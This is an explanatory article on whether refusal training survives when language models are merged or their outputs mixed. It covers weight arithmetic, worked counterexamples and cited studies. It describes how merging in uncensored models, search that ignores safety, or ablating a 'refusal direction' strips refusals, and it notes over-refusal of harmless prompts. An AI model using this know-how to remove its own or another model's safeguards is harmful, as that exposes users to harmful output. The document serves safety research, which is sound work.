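# Does Safety Survive When Safe AI Models Are Combined?

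## What it means for a model to be safe and for models to be combined

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training one from scratch is expensive, so people who want several strengths in one system often combine existing models. Some do arithmetic on the models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, to produce a single new model. Others leave the models unchanged and blend their predictions as they write. Neither method needs further training, and the first has become routine. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that public repositories hold tens of thousands of models merged this way.

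Most widely used models have also had safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. The standard methods for combining models aim to preserve skills and do not account for refusals. A combination may therefore be unsafe even if the original models, called *parent models*, are all safe. Whether it is safe depends on how one measures safety, how the models are combined, and which parents were safe. A *merged model* is a single new model whose weights are computed from the parents' weights.

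### How a model writes

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, a model computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token v in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

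p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where z is the logit and the sum runs over all tokens u.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service model with four options for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Softmax converts their logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model would look up the order every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the model would deny the request about once in fifty tries. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. The probability of a denial rises to 0.079 at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.001 at 0.5.

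The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of the complete response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A model's safety therefore depends partly on its decoder. A test that uses greedy decoding covers only one response per prompt and misses responses that include a less likely token.

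### Refusal as a trained behaviour

After its first, general training, a model mostly continues the text it is given, harmful or not. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To teach refusal, developers add harmful prompts paired with responses that decline them, and training makes those responses more likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

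How firmly a model learns to refuse harmful requests depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) started from the same untuned models and taught refusal in three ways: imitation of good responses, imitation with written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour one response in a pair over the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the share of prompts that led to each outcome was as follows.

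| Training | Complied with harmful prompts (StrongREJECT test) | Complied with harmful prompts (WildJailbreak test) | Refused harmless prompts (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Imitation | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |

Refusal is therefore a tendency that varies in strength, and it leads models to turn away some harmless requests too. It is stored in the same weights as every other skill, so arithmetic on those weights can disturb it. In the bottom row, a single model complies with about one in eighty harmful prompts on one test and more than one in five on another.

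### Risk, and how tests estimate it

A definition of safety that does not hang on any particular test starts from the responses themselves. Take a prompt and collect every complete response to it that would count as harmful. This is the *unsafe set*, U. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, define a model's *risk* as the total probability it gives to that set:

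risk = p(U) = Σ p(y), summed over all responses y in U.

The definition makes sense even if nobody can list U, and Kalai and colleagues prove results that hold for any U.

The set has to contain complete responses, because the opening words of a response are a poor guide to the rest. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a model fine-tuned on harmful examples gave a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal for 32 requests. For 22 of those requests, it opened with a refusal and then produced harmful content.

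The definition also implies that no model that samples from its full vocabulary is perfectly safe. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every token some probability, and every harmful response therefore has some probability too, though the total risk may be very small.

Nobody can add up p(U) directly, so researchers estimate it. They send the model a list of harmful requests, have a judge (a person or, more often, another model) label each response, and report the *attack success rate*, the share of requests with which the model complied. Some report the refusal rate instead, which is roughly the complement, though a garbled or evasive response is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends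 on the set of harmful requests, the definition of harm and the conditions of the attack, so changing any of these changes what the rate measures. They also distinguish the rate for a single attempt from the rate for the best of many attempts, which can be much higher. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, a hundred independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

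The measured compliance rate also depends on the judge. Ma and colleagues used two automatic judges and counted a success only when both called the response unsafe. This rule matched their own labels on 84% of 100 hand-labelled responses. One of the two judges, used alone, would have given rates 10 to 40 percentage points higher. Under the two-judge rule, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a popular open model, complied with 48% of 400 harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports about 70% compliance for the same model, but on a different set of requests, so both figures can be right.

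A model that scores zero on a safety benchmark may still comply with some harmful requests. One of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, complied with none of 420 StrongREJECT prompts. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, and the same model complied 3.4% of the time on WildJailbreak.

In practice, a "safe" model is one that complies with harmful requests at a measured rate below some threshold, on a given test, with a given judge and decoder. Laboratories report safety as rates of this kind. For example, Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5 gives its rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and of over-refusal, and compares them with those of other models. The two instruction-tuned models that Ma and colleagues call "strongly aligned" complied with 17% and 20% of harmful requests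 before merging, so both would count as unsafe under a stricter threshold.

### The operations

The simplest way to combine models is to average their weights. Write θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the parents' weights, and choose shares w₁, w₂ and so on that are not negative and add up to one. Then

θ(merged) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

The parent models must have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. In nearly all practical cases, they must also descend from the same starting model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that one can reorder a network's internal units without changing what it computes, so two models trained separately may keep the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated things. Fine-tuning from a common start keeps the units in place, but it does not make the average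 safe, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

A second method works with changes instead of whole models. Subtract the starting model's weights θ₀ from a fine-tuned model's weights and the result is a *task vector*, τ = θ − θ₀, a record of everything the fine-tuning altered. One can then add several of these to the starting model:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ, called a *merging coefficient*, sets how much of that change is added. If the coefficients add up to one, the θ₀ terms cancel and the formula is weight averaging again. If they add up to more, the merged model can lie outside the range spanned by its parents, where no parent has been tested. TIES and DARE are two common refinements. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, picks one sign for each weight, and averages the entries that have that sign. DARE sets a random fraction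 p of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that each entry keeps its expected value.

The remaining operations leave the weights alone and mix predictions. In *probability mixing*, every parent reads the text so far, and the system averages their next-token probabilities before choosing a token:

p(v) = w₁p₁(v) + w₂p₂(v) + …

*Logit mixing* averages the logits instead. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, softmax then gives

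p(v) ∝ p₁(v)^w₁ × p₂(v)^w₂ × …

where the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to one. The two rules can disagree sharply. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. One parent gives the complying token a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0.5. With equal shares, probability mixing gives it 0.255 and logit mixing gives it about 0.09. A product lets one parent's very low probability pull the result down, where an average lets the other parent's high one hold it up.

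*Per-response mixing* is cruder. The system picks one parent at random, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, and lets it write the whole response. The probability of any complete response y is then w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + …, and adding this up over the unsafe set gives

risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where r₁ and r₂ are the parents' own risks. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use the same sum for accuracy: a mixture of whole responses is exactly as accurate as its parents are on average, so it cannot beat the best of them.

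The formulas for probability mixing and per-response mixing look alike, but the first averages the probabilities of individual tokens and the second averages those of whole responses. In per-response mixing one parent writes the entire response, whereas in probability mixing each parent has to continue text that it might never have begun itself. Chan and colleagues show that combining models at these two levels can give very different results, although they multiplied probabilities instead of averaging them. They gave the small model GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions likely under both. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured answers such as Carl Sagan, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.958 with those for a prompt that asked directly for someone who was both a physicist and an author. Multiplying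 token by token gave too much weight to bland endings like "a great guy", and the correlation was only 0.090.

A merged model takes no more compute to run than one parent, while token-by-token mixing runs all the parents at every step. The parents in token-by-token mixing need not share weights or even an architecture, but they do need a common set of tokens or, as in the work of Chan and colleagues, a translation of each model's predictions into bytes. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) instead studies what separate systems can do when they pass work to each other.

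### What it takes for safety to survive

The claim that safety survives a combination has a strong, a middle and a weak version. In the strong version, the combination is no riskier than its safest parent. In the middle version, it is no riskier than the average of its parents' risks, weighted by their shares. In the weak version, it is no riskier than its riskiest parent. If two parents have risks of 1% and 5% and equal shares, the three limits on the combination's risk are 1%, 3% and 5%. The risk of per-response mixing always equals the weighted average, so it meets the middle standard, but it meets the strong one only if all parents with nonzero shares are equally risky.

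No rule that simple holds for merged weights, as two results in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrate. The paper scores models for alignment, where higher is safer, and reports the merges that did best on specialist knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 97.9 and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model, scored 48.3. A TIES merge of the two scored 89.3, well above their average of about 73. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 91.5 and MAmmoTH-2, a science model, scored 64.8. Their TIES merge scored 72.7, below their average of about 78. Judged against these averages, safety survived at the middle strength in the first pair and only at the weakest in the second.

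It also matters whether a safety claim applies to each prompt or to a whole test. If one parent complies with the first five of 100 harmful prompts and the other complies with the next five, both have an attack success rate of 5%. A combination that also scores 5% is no riskier than its safest parent on the test as a whole. But at least one parent refused each prompt, so the combination would have to score zero to meet the strongest standard on every prompt. Theoretical guarantees usually apply to each prompt, while experiments nearly always report averages.

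### Which parents are safe

How much reassurance each version offers depends on the parent models. If every parent's risk is below the safety threshold, even the weakest version is enough, because a combination no riskier than its riskiest parent is also below the threshold. The open question in this case is whether combining can damage something that all the parents share.

If one parent is unsafe, the weakest version guarantees almost nothing. When the parents' risks are 1% and 60%, it allows the combined model a risk of 60%, and the middle version with equal shares allows 30.5%. The issue in this case is how much of the unsafe parent's behaviour the combined model inherits.

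In the third case, only one parent had safety training. This *safety specialist* was fine-tuned mainly to refuse harmful requests, while the others were fine-tuned on subjects such as mathematics or medicine, with no training for or against refusal. Refusal is then one of several skills that compete in the merged weights, and the hope is that the merged model will be about as safe as the specialist. The other parents may score as badly on a safety test as a model whose refusals were deliberately removed. But their task vectors don't reflect any training against refusal, so there is little reason to expect them to affect a merge in the same way as that model would.

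Ma and colleagues compare the first two cases directly. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with an attack success rate of 20%, and merged into it either a harmless mathematics skill or a model fine-tuned to remove refusals. With the mathematics skill, the rate never rose above 20% and fell as low as 9%, a drop they attribute mostly to how the judges scored copyright requests. With the uncensored model, it rose to 61%. Results differed by no more than 3.5 points across four merging methods, so the choice of parent mattered far more than the choice of method. The starting model also mattered. On Mistral, which already complied with 48% of the requests, merging in either the mathematics skill or the uncensored model raised the rate to between 51% and 65%.

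A model trained for safety can also destroy the skill of the model it is merged with. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify text. Refusal carried over in every merge, but the ability to classify was largely lost. The paper attributes this to the refusal task vector being four to five times as large as the classification task vector in each layer. If the refusal task vector had been smaller, or the classification task vector larger, the merges might well have kept classification and lost refusal.

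## Why averaging weights carries no guarantee

A merged model can be less safe than any of its parents, even if the parents give the same answer to every input. A network with two hidden units is enough to prove this.

### A counterexample with two hidden units

The function relu(x) returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every input. Its two hidden units multiply the input by 1 and −1, respectively, and then apply relu. The output layer multiplies their results by 1 and −1, respectively, and adds them. Suppose x is a score for how harmful a request is, and a filter refuses the request whenever the network's output exceeds 1.

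Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped. It computes the same function, so its filter refuses the same requests. But each weight in B is the negative of the weight in the same position in A, so averaging the two networks sets every weight to zero.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output | Filter refuses when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x | x > 1 |
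| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x | x > 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | never |

Averaging A and B in unequal shares reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If A has share w, the merged network returns (2w − 1)²x. With three quarters of A and one quarter of B, the output is x/4, so the filter refuses only requests that score above 4.

Weight averaging therefore fails even the weakest standard, that a combination be no riskier than its riskiest parent. Testing the parents more thoroughly would not help, because A and B pass every test. Proving that an average is safe requires an assumption about how the parents' weights relate to each other, not just about how the parents behave.

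Such mismatches can occur in far more ways in large networks. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, so a single layer of ten units has 3,628,800.

### Why a common starting model usually helps

Parents fine-tuned from the same starting model mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to swap units. Suppose two developers start from network A. One raises the first unit's incoming weight from 1 to 1.2, and the other does the same to its outgoing weight. For positive x, both parents return 1.2x. In their average, both weights are 1.1, so it returns 1.21x, which is only 0.01x more than either parent. With the swapped units, the weights differed by 2 instead of 0.2, which is ten times as much, and the error was x, which is a hundred times as large.

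Real parents can be very close in this sense. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained to answer directly with a sibling trained to reason at length. The cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.99 in every layer. But models with similar weights can still behave very differently. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, every layer of two fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity to the starting model above 0.9998, yet one refused 88% of adversarial harmful prompts and the other refused 0.8%.

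Researchers usually test whether two models can be averaged by looking for a *loss barrier*, a rise in error on the straight line between their weights, above the average of the two ends. If there is none, the models have *linear mode connectivity*. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) traces the idea to studies from 2018 that joined trained networks by paths of low error. In 2020 researchers found straight paths of this kind between networks that had shared the first part of their training. Later work achieved the same for separately trained networks by first reordering their units to match. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint:

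loss barrier ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how sharply the error can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents' weights.

The bound concerns average error on a chosen dataset. If harmful prompts are absent from that dataset, or make up one in ten thousand examples, a merged model could stop refusing them entirely with almost no visible barrier. Linear mode connectivity is also a property of models trained on the same task. Parent models with different specialities may have quite different errors on any one test, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*.

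### What the merged model computes, to first and second order

A Taylor expansion shows what averaging does to an output. Let f(θ) be one output of a model with weights θ, such as the logit of a particular token after a particular prompt. Near the starting model θ₀,

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + g·τ + ½ τᵀHτ

where τ is a task vector, g holds the first derivatives of f with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives. Apply this to two parents θ₁ and θ₂ and to their average with shares w and 1 − w. The result is

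f(merged) ≈ w f(θ₁) + (1 − w) f(θ₂) − ½ w(1 − w) dᵀHd, with d = θ₁ − θ₂.

To first order, the merged model's output is the average of its parents' outputs. When f is a logit, this is logit mixing, so weight averaging approximates running all the parents and averaging their logits, but takes less compute. The last term is the error of this approximation, which is exactly 0.01x in the example with weights of 1.2.

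The error term grows with the square of the distance between the parents and, if H is roughly constant, is largest when the parents are weighted equally. It can raise or lower the logit of a refusal, and the parents' outputs alone are not enough to determine which. Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, uses the same expansion to show that the error is at most ½ w(1 − w) times the squared distance times the largest curvature along the line. Nobody can compute that curvature exactly for a large model, so Xia estimates it from the model's gradients on random text.

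The first-order picture helps to explain *model soups*, which are made by averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned on the same task with different settings. Zhou and colleagues made soups of three image classifiers and compared each soup with the average of the three models' outputs. The two accuracies rose and fell together. At each layer, the soup's internal features were also close to the average of the parent models' features, in both direction and length, and the same was true of averaged models whose parents had learned different tasks. Zhou and colleagues call this *cross-task linearity*. They don't expect it to hold for arbitrary networks, and they link it to how flat the error surface is and how close the parents are.

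### How far real models depart from linearity

To measure the error in each layer, Xia applied half of that layer's change and compared the output with the midpoint between the outputs for no change and for the full change. The gap, as a share of the full change in output, averaged 0.240 for models with 1.5 billion weights and 0.171 for models with 7 billion. It was highest in the early layers and fell towards the later ones, apart from a spike near the third layer of the larger model. It is unclear which models these were, because Xia's text refers to DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, but the chart's heading names Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math. *M-Loss* (2026) defines a similar gap between a merged model's outputs and the average of its parents' outputs, which developers can estimate from a small amount of unlabelled data.

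A real merge changes all layers at once, and the resulting errors may not cancel out. Li, Han and Ji (2026), in *Change Partners at Every Layer*, fine-tuned an image model on 100 tasks and merged the results in groups. When a model had the same merging partners at every layer, as in any ordinary merge, the shifts from different layers tended to point the same way and add up. Drawing new partners at random, either for each layer or for each weight matrix within a layer, raised accuracy by 1.0 to 6.8 percentage points in all 24 settings tested.

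Li and colleagues also tested how well first derivatives predict the effect of a merge. With plain addition of task vectors in groups of ten, the prediction error was 0.37 times the true change when they applied a quarter of the merge, 0.67 times at half, and 1.08 times for the whole merge. Predicting no change would have given exactly 1, so for the whole merge the derivatives were less accurate than that. This does not contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues, who interpolated between two known endpoints, which is easier than extrapolating from a single point.

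The accuracy of a first-order forecast also depends on where one takes the derivatives. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) added a fifth of one task vector to an image model already fine-tuned on another task, and compared the actual change in its outputs with a first-order forecast. The forecast had a cosine similarity of 0.949 to the actual change when they took derivatives at the fine-tuned model, but only 0.122, which is almost useless, when they took them at the original pretrained model. The gap appeared within the first few dozen steps of fine-tuning. It was narrower in small pilots with language models. For Pythia-1.4B, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.98 with derivatives from the fine-tuned model and 0.53 to 0.54 with derivatives from the pretrained one.

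Measuring how much each task vector weakens refusal in the starting model and adding up the results is therefore not a reliable way to predict their combined effect, because adding the first vector changes how the model responds to the second. The examples that follow ignore this interaction and assume that logits are exactly linear in the weights, but refusals can still disappear under that assumption.

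### Small losses that add up

Take one harmful prompt and two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. With only two options, softmax depends on nothing but the difference between their logits. Call that difference the *margin*, m. The probability of refusal is then the logistic function of the margin:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

An aligned starting model has a margin of +5. Three developers each fine-tune it for a different skill, and each round of fine-tuning happens to lower the margin by 2.

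| Model | Margin | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned starting model | +5 | 99% |
| Each of the three parents | +3 | 95% |
| Average of the three parents | +3 | 95% |
| Starting model plus two task vectors | +1 | 73% |
| Starting model plus all three task vectors | −1 | 27% |

Each parent would do only four points worse than the starting model on a safety test, although each has lost two fifths of its margin. The logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so the first loss has little effect on the result, but further losses of the same size worsen it by 22 and then 46 points. A developer who tested the three parents and then added up their task vectors would have had little warning of these larger drops.

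Averaging does no harm here because it adds only a third of each task vector. If each vector is scaled by a common coefficient λ, the margin is 5 − 6λ, so at λ = 5/6 the model is as likely to refuse as to comply.

If logits were linear in the weights, the merged model's margin for this two-token choice would be the average of the parents' margins, so averaging would guarantee a margin no lower than the lowest parent's. If all the parents' margins were positive, the merged model's risk would also be no higher than the average of their risks, because the curve of risk against margin bends upwards in that range. The swapped units break this guarantee because the logits are not linear in the weights, but adding task vectors at full strength breaks it even when the logits are linear.

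Task vectors for different skills tend to be almost perpendicular, but this offers little protection because they can still all lower the margin. Suppose each of three task vectors has a component of −2 along the one direction in weight space that affects the margin, and a component of 20 along a direction of its own. The cosine similarity of any two is 4/404, or about 0.01, yet their effects on the margin add up to −6. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* reports a similarity of 0.011 between its refusal and classification task vectors, but a similarity that low does not rule out a shared effect on refusal.

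### Safety training that averaging dilutes

But averaging weakens refusal when the starting model is unsafe and only one parent learned to refuse. Suppose the starting model has a margin of −3, so it refuses 5% of the time. Safety training adds 6, which gives the safety specialist a margin of +3 and a refusal rate of 95%. The other parents learned skills that don't change the margin. Averaging the specialist with one of them halves the safety update, so the margin becomes 0 and the refusal rate 50%. Averaging it with four of them leaves a fifth of the update, which gives a margin of −1.8 and a refusal rate of 14%.

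Per-response mixing of the same five parents would refuse 23% of the time, since it would pick the specialist for one response in five. The merged model's risk is therefore higher than its parents' average, though no higher than that of the riskiest parent. Averaging margins is worse than averaging probabilities when most parents have negative margins.

Adding the task vectors at full strength would have kept the specialist's 95%, because the other skills don't change the margin. So the safer choice of coefficients depends on where the refusals come from. Large coefficients multiply the erosion when every parent inherited its refusals from an aligned starting model, while small ones dilute refusals that come from a single task vector. A developer who adds a safety specialist to skills that erode refusal has both problems, and adjusting a shared coefficient to reduce one makes the other worse.

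Behaviour that depends on a margin can also switch on or off quite suddenly while the weights change smoothly. Yang and colleagues mixed their direct and reasoning models in different proportions. For one pair, 0% of responses used explicit thinking when the reasoning model made up three tenths of the mix, 64% when it made up half, and 100% when it made up seven tenths.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* provides data for a rough check of the dilution arithmetic. Its starting model refused 28.7% of adversarial prompts, and a version trained on 9,000 refusal examples refused 77.0%. If we treat these rates as though they came from a single prompt, and assume that the classification training did not change the margin, half of the refusal update should give a refusal rate of about 54%. The averaged model refused 58.8%. Training on the full data produced a much larger refusal update and raised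 refusals to 88.0%. For that update, the same calculation predicts 63%, but the merged model refused 81.1%. The formula correctly predicts that merging lowers the refusal rate from that of the refusal-trained model, but it is a poor guide to the size of the loss. This is unsurprising, since it treats all prompts as one and ignores curvature.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Some evidence suggests that a single number like the margin corresponds to something real inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Subtracting the average activations over many harmless prompts from the average over many harmful ones gives a *refusal direction*, r. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing the activations' component along r at every layer and token led chat models that had refused nearly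 all of 100 harmful requests to produce unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions.

If refusal depends mainly on how far the activations extend along r, the margin is roughly that distance, rescaled and shifted. A fine-tuned skill then weakens refusal to the extent that it moves the activations back along r, regardless of its other effects.

Later work has complicated the claim that there is just one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to saying that a question is incomplete. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along almost any of them made it refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests,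 and mainly the style of the refusals differed. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful prompts in three models. Removing the direction for a single kind usually had much less effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core but also have features specific to a topic or style. A merged model that kept the core but lost some of those features might refuse as often as before, but in different words.

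The result of a merge depends on whether the parents use the same directions. Consider a simplified parent whose early layers add a signal along r₁ when a request is harmful, and whose later layers refuse in proportion to the signal along r₁. A second parent does the same with r₂. In the averaged model, the early layers add a signal along (r₁ + r₂)/2, and the later layers measure it along that same average. If c is the cosine similarity of r₁ and r₂, the refusal signal has (1 + c)/2 of its original strength. Suppose again that the margin is −3 without a signal and +3 with a full one, so both parents refuse 95% of the time.

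| Cosine similarity of the parents' directions | Remaining signal | Refusal probability after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.72 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 0% | 5% |

The bottom row is the swapped-units network again, where B's weights are A's with every sign reversed, so the two cancel completely when averaged. Adding more parents can increase the loss. Averaging four parents whose directions are perpendicular to one another keeps a quarter of the signal, and the resulting model refuses 18% of the time, although each parent refuses 95% of the time.

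Parents that learned skills from one aligned model probably inherit its refusal directions, so they should sit near the top of the table, where the main danger is gradual loss of margin. The directions are less certain to match if the parents learned to refuse separately. Nguyen and colleagues compared refusal directions after training the same untuned model by imitation, by imitation with written reasoning, and by preference optimisation. Each method moved the direction away from the untuned model's and from the other two. The directions from plain imitation and preference optimisation were closer to each other than either was to the direction from imitation with written reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between the closer two fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers. Nguyen and colleagues did not merge these models, but the table suggests that averaging two parents this similar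 would lose only a little refusal, and that using a parent trained with written reasoning would be riskier.

An unsafe parent can weaken refusal in the averaged model even if it shares the direction r with the safe parent. People remove refusals from open models by editing the weights so that no layer adds anything along r. If the edited model is otherwise identical to the safe parent, the later layers of the average still respond to r, but the early layers add only half as much along it, which lowers refusal to 50% in the example above.

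## What happens to refusals after merging

In experiments, some merged language models refuse harmful requests about as often as their safest parent, while others refuse less often than their least safe parent. The difference seems to depend partly on which parents had learned to refuse and how the researchers chose the merging coefficients.

### Merging in a less safe parent

Hammoud and colleagues first raised this question in 2024. They merged chat models trained to refuse with specialist models in biology, science or mathematics that complied with many more harmful requests. They gave each merged model 1,733 harmful prompts from the public dataset BeaverTails. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the alignment score is the percentage labelled safe.

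Hammoud and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the merging coefficients. The first was to try many settings by hand. The second used an evolutionary algorithm, which tried a batch of settings, kept those whose merged models did best on questions about the specialist subject, and tried new settings close to them. The third used the same algorithm but also rewarded merged models for refusing harmful questions. To get example refusals, they used an uncensored model to write harmful questions, put each question to all the parent models, and kept one refusal per question. One of their merging methods, DARE-TIES, drops entries at random as DARE does and then applies TIES.

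| Parents and their alignment scores | Merging method | Settings tried by hand | Tuned on subject questions | Tuned on subject questions and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH-2 64.8 | TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH-2 64.8 | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
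| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH-2 65.0 | TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH-2 65.0 | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |

When the algorithm used only subject questions, merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 scored about 61, below both parents. They were only three or four points below MAmmoTH-2, a gap little larger than chance could produce on 1,733 prompts. The drop was clearer in the three-parent merges, which scored below 50, about 16 points under the least aligned parent. They therefore fail even the weakest standard for safety surviving a merge. This could happen if the search selected large coefficients, which would add up the two specialists' losses of margin.

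The specialist skill hardly depended on which coefficients the search chose. Across the table's six merges of Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM, accuracy on biology questions stayed between 73.2% and 74.1%, while alignment ranged from 79.8 to 96.1. Many settings are about equally good for the skill, and an algorithm that measures only the skill chooses among them without regard to safety. Incidental details can change its choice. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the machine-written biology questions with questions from existing test sets, the alignment of the TIES merge rose from 79.8 to 89.7, although they still gave the algorithm no refusals.

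Adding refusals to the tuning took little data. The Llama-3 merge scored 95.6 with 200 questions of each kind and 96.0 with 1,000. But adding refusals did not always restore the safer parent's score. The merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 reached about 78, the average of the two parents' scores and 13 points below Mistral's. The approach also needs at least one parent that refuses, or there are no refusals to copy.

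Hammoud and colleagues computed each task vector by subtracting the chat model's weights from the specialist's, which made safety losses more likely. Each vector contains every difference between the two models, including any safety training that the specialist lacks. Adding it to the chat model supplies the specialist's skill but may also undo part of that training.

Ma and colleagues later merged each of three chat models with either a mathematics skill or an uncensored version of the same model, to separate the effect of the parent from the effect of the coefficients. They used four merging methods and five fixed coefficients, which gave 120 merged models, and tested each one on the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. The table shows the attack success rates for task arithmetic, which simply adds a task vector.

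| Starting model | Added task vector | Unmerged | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
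| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The 2024 paper is subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". In this grid, the size of the effect depends on how much of the uncensored task vector is added. Adding a fifth of it raised Qwen's rate by about 7 points and Llama's by about 1. A coefficient of 1 gives back the uncensored model, because it adds the whole difference between that model and the starting model.

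Parents labelled "uncensored" vary in how much harm they do to a merge. Ma and colleagues tested six public versions of Qwen that their makers describe as uncensored or stripped of refusals. Five complied with between 42% and 68% of the requests. The sixth complied with only 21%, about as often as the original, and merging it in did no measurable damage. More compliant parents produced more compliant merges, though not in strict proportion. Three of the other five had compliance rates of 61%, 63% and 68% on their own, and merging them into Qwen at a coefficient of 0.6 gave rates of 46%, 47% and 62%, respectively.

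These later results narrow the claim from 2024. An unsafe parent does pass on its behaviour, but the low scores that Hammoud and colleagues found also depended on a search that ignored safety. The mathematics rows show that a merge can lose refusals even when none of its parents is unsafe. The 2024 experiments could not show this because all of their specialists were much less aligned than the chat models.

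### Adding an ordinary skill to a model that already refuses

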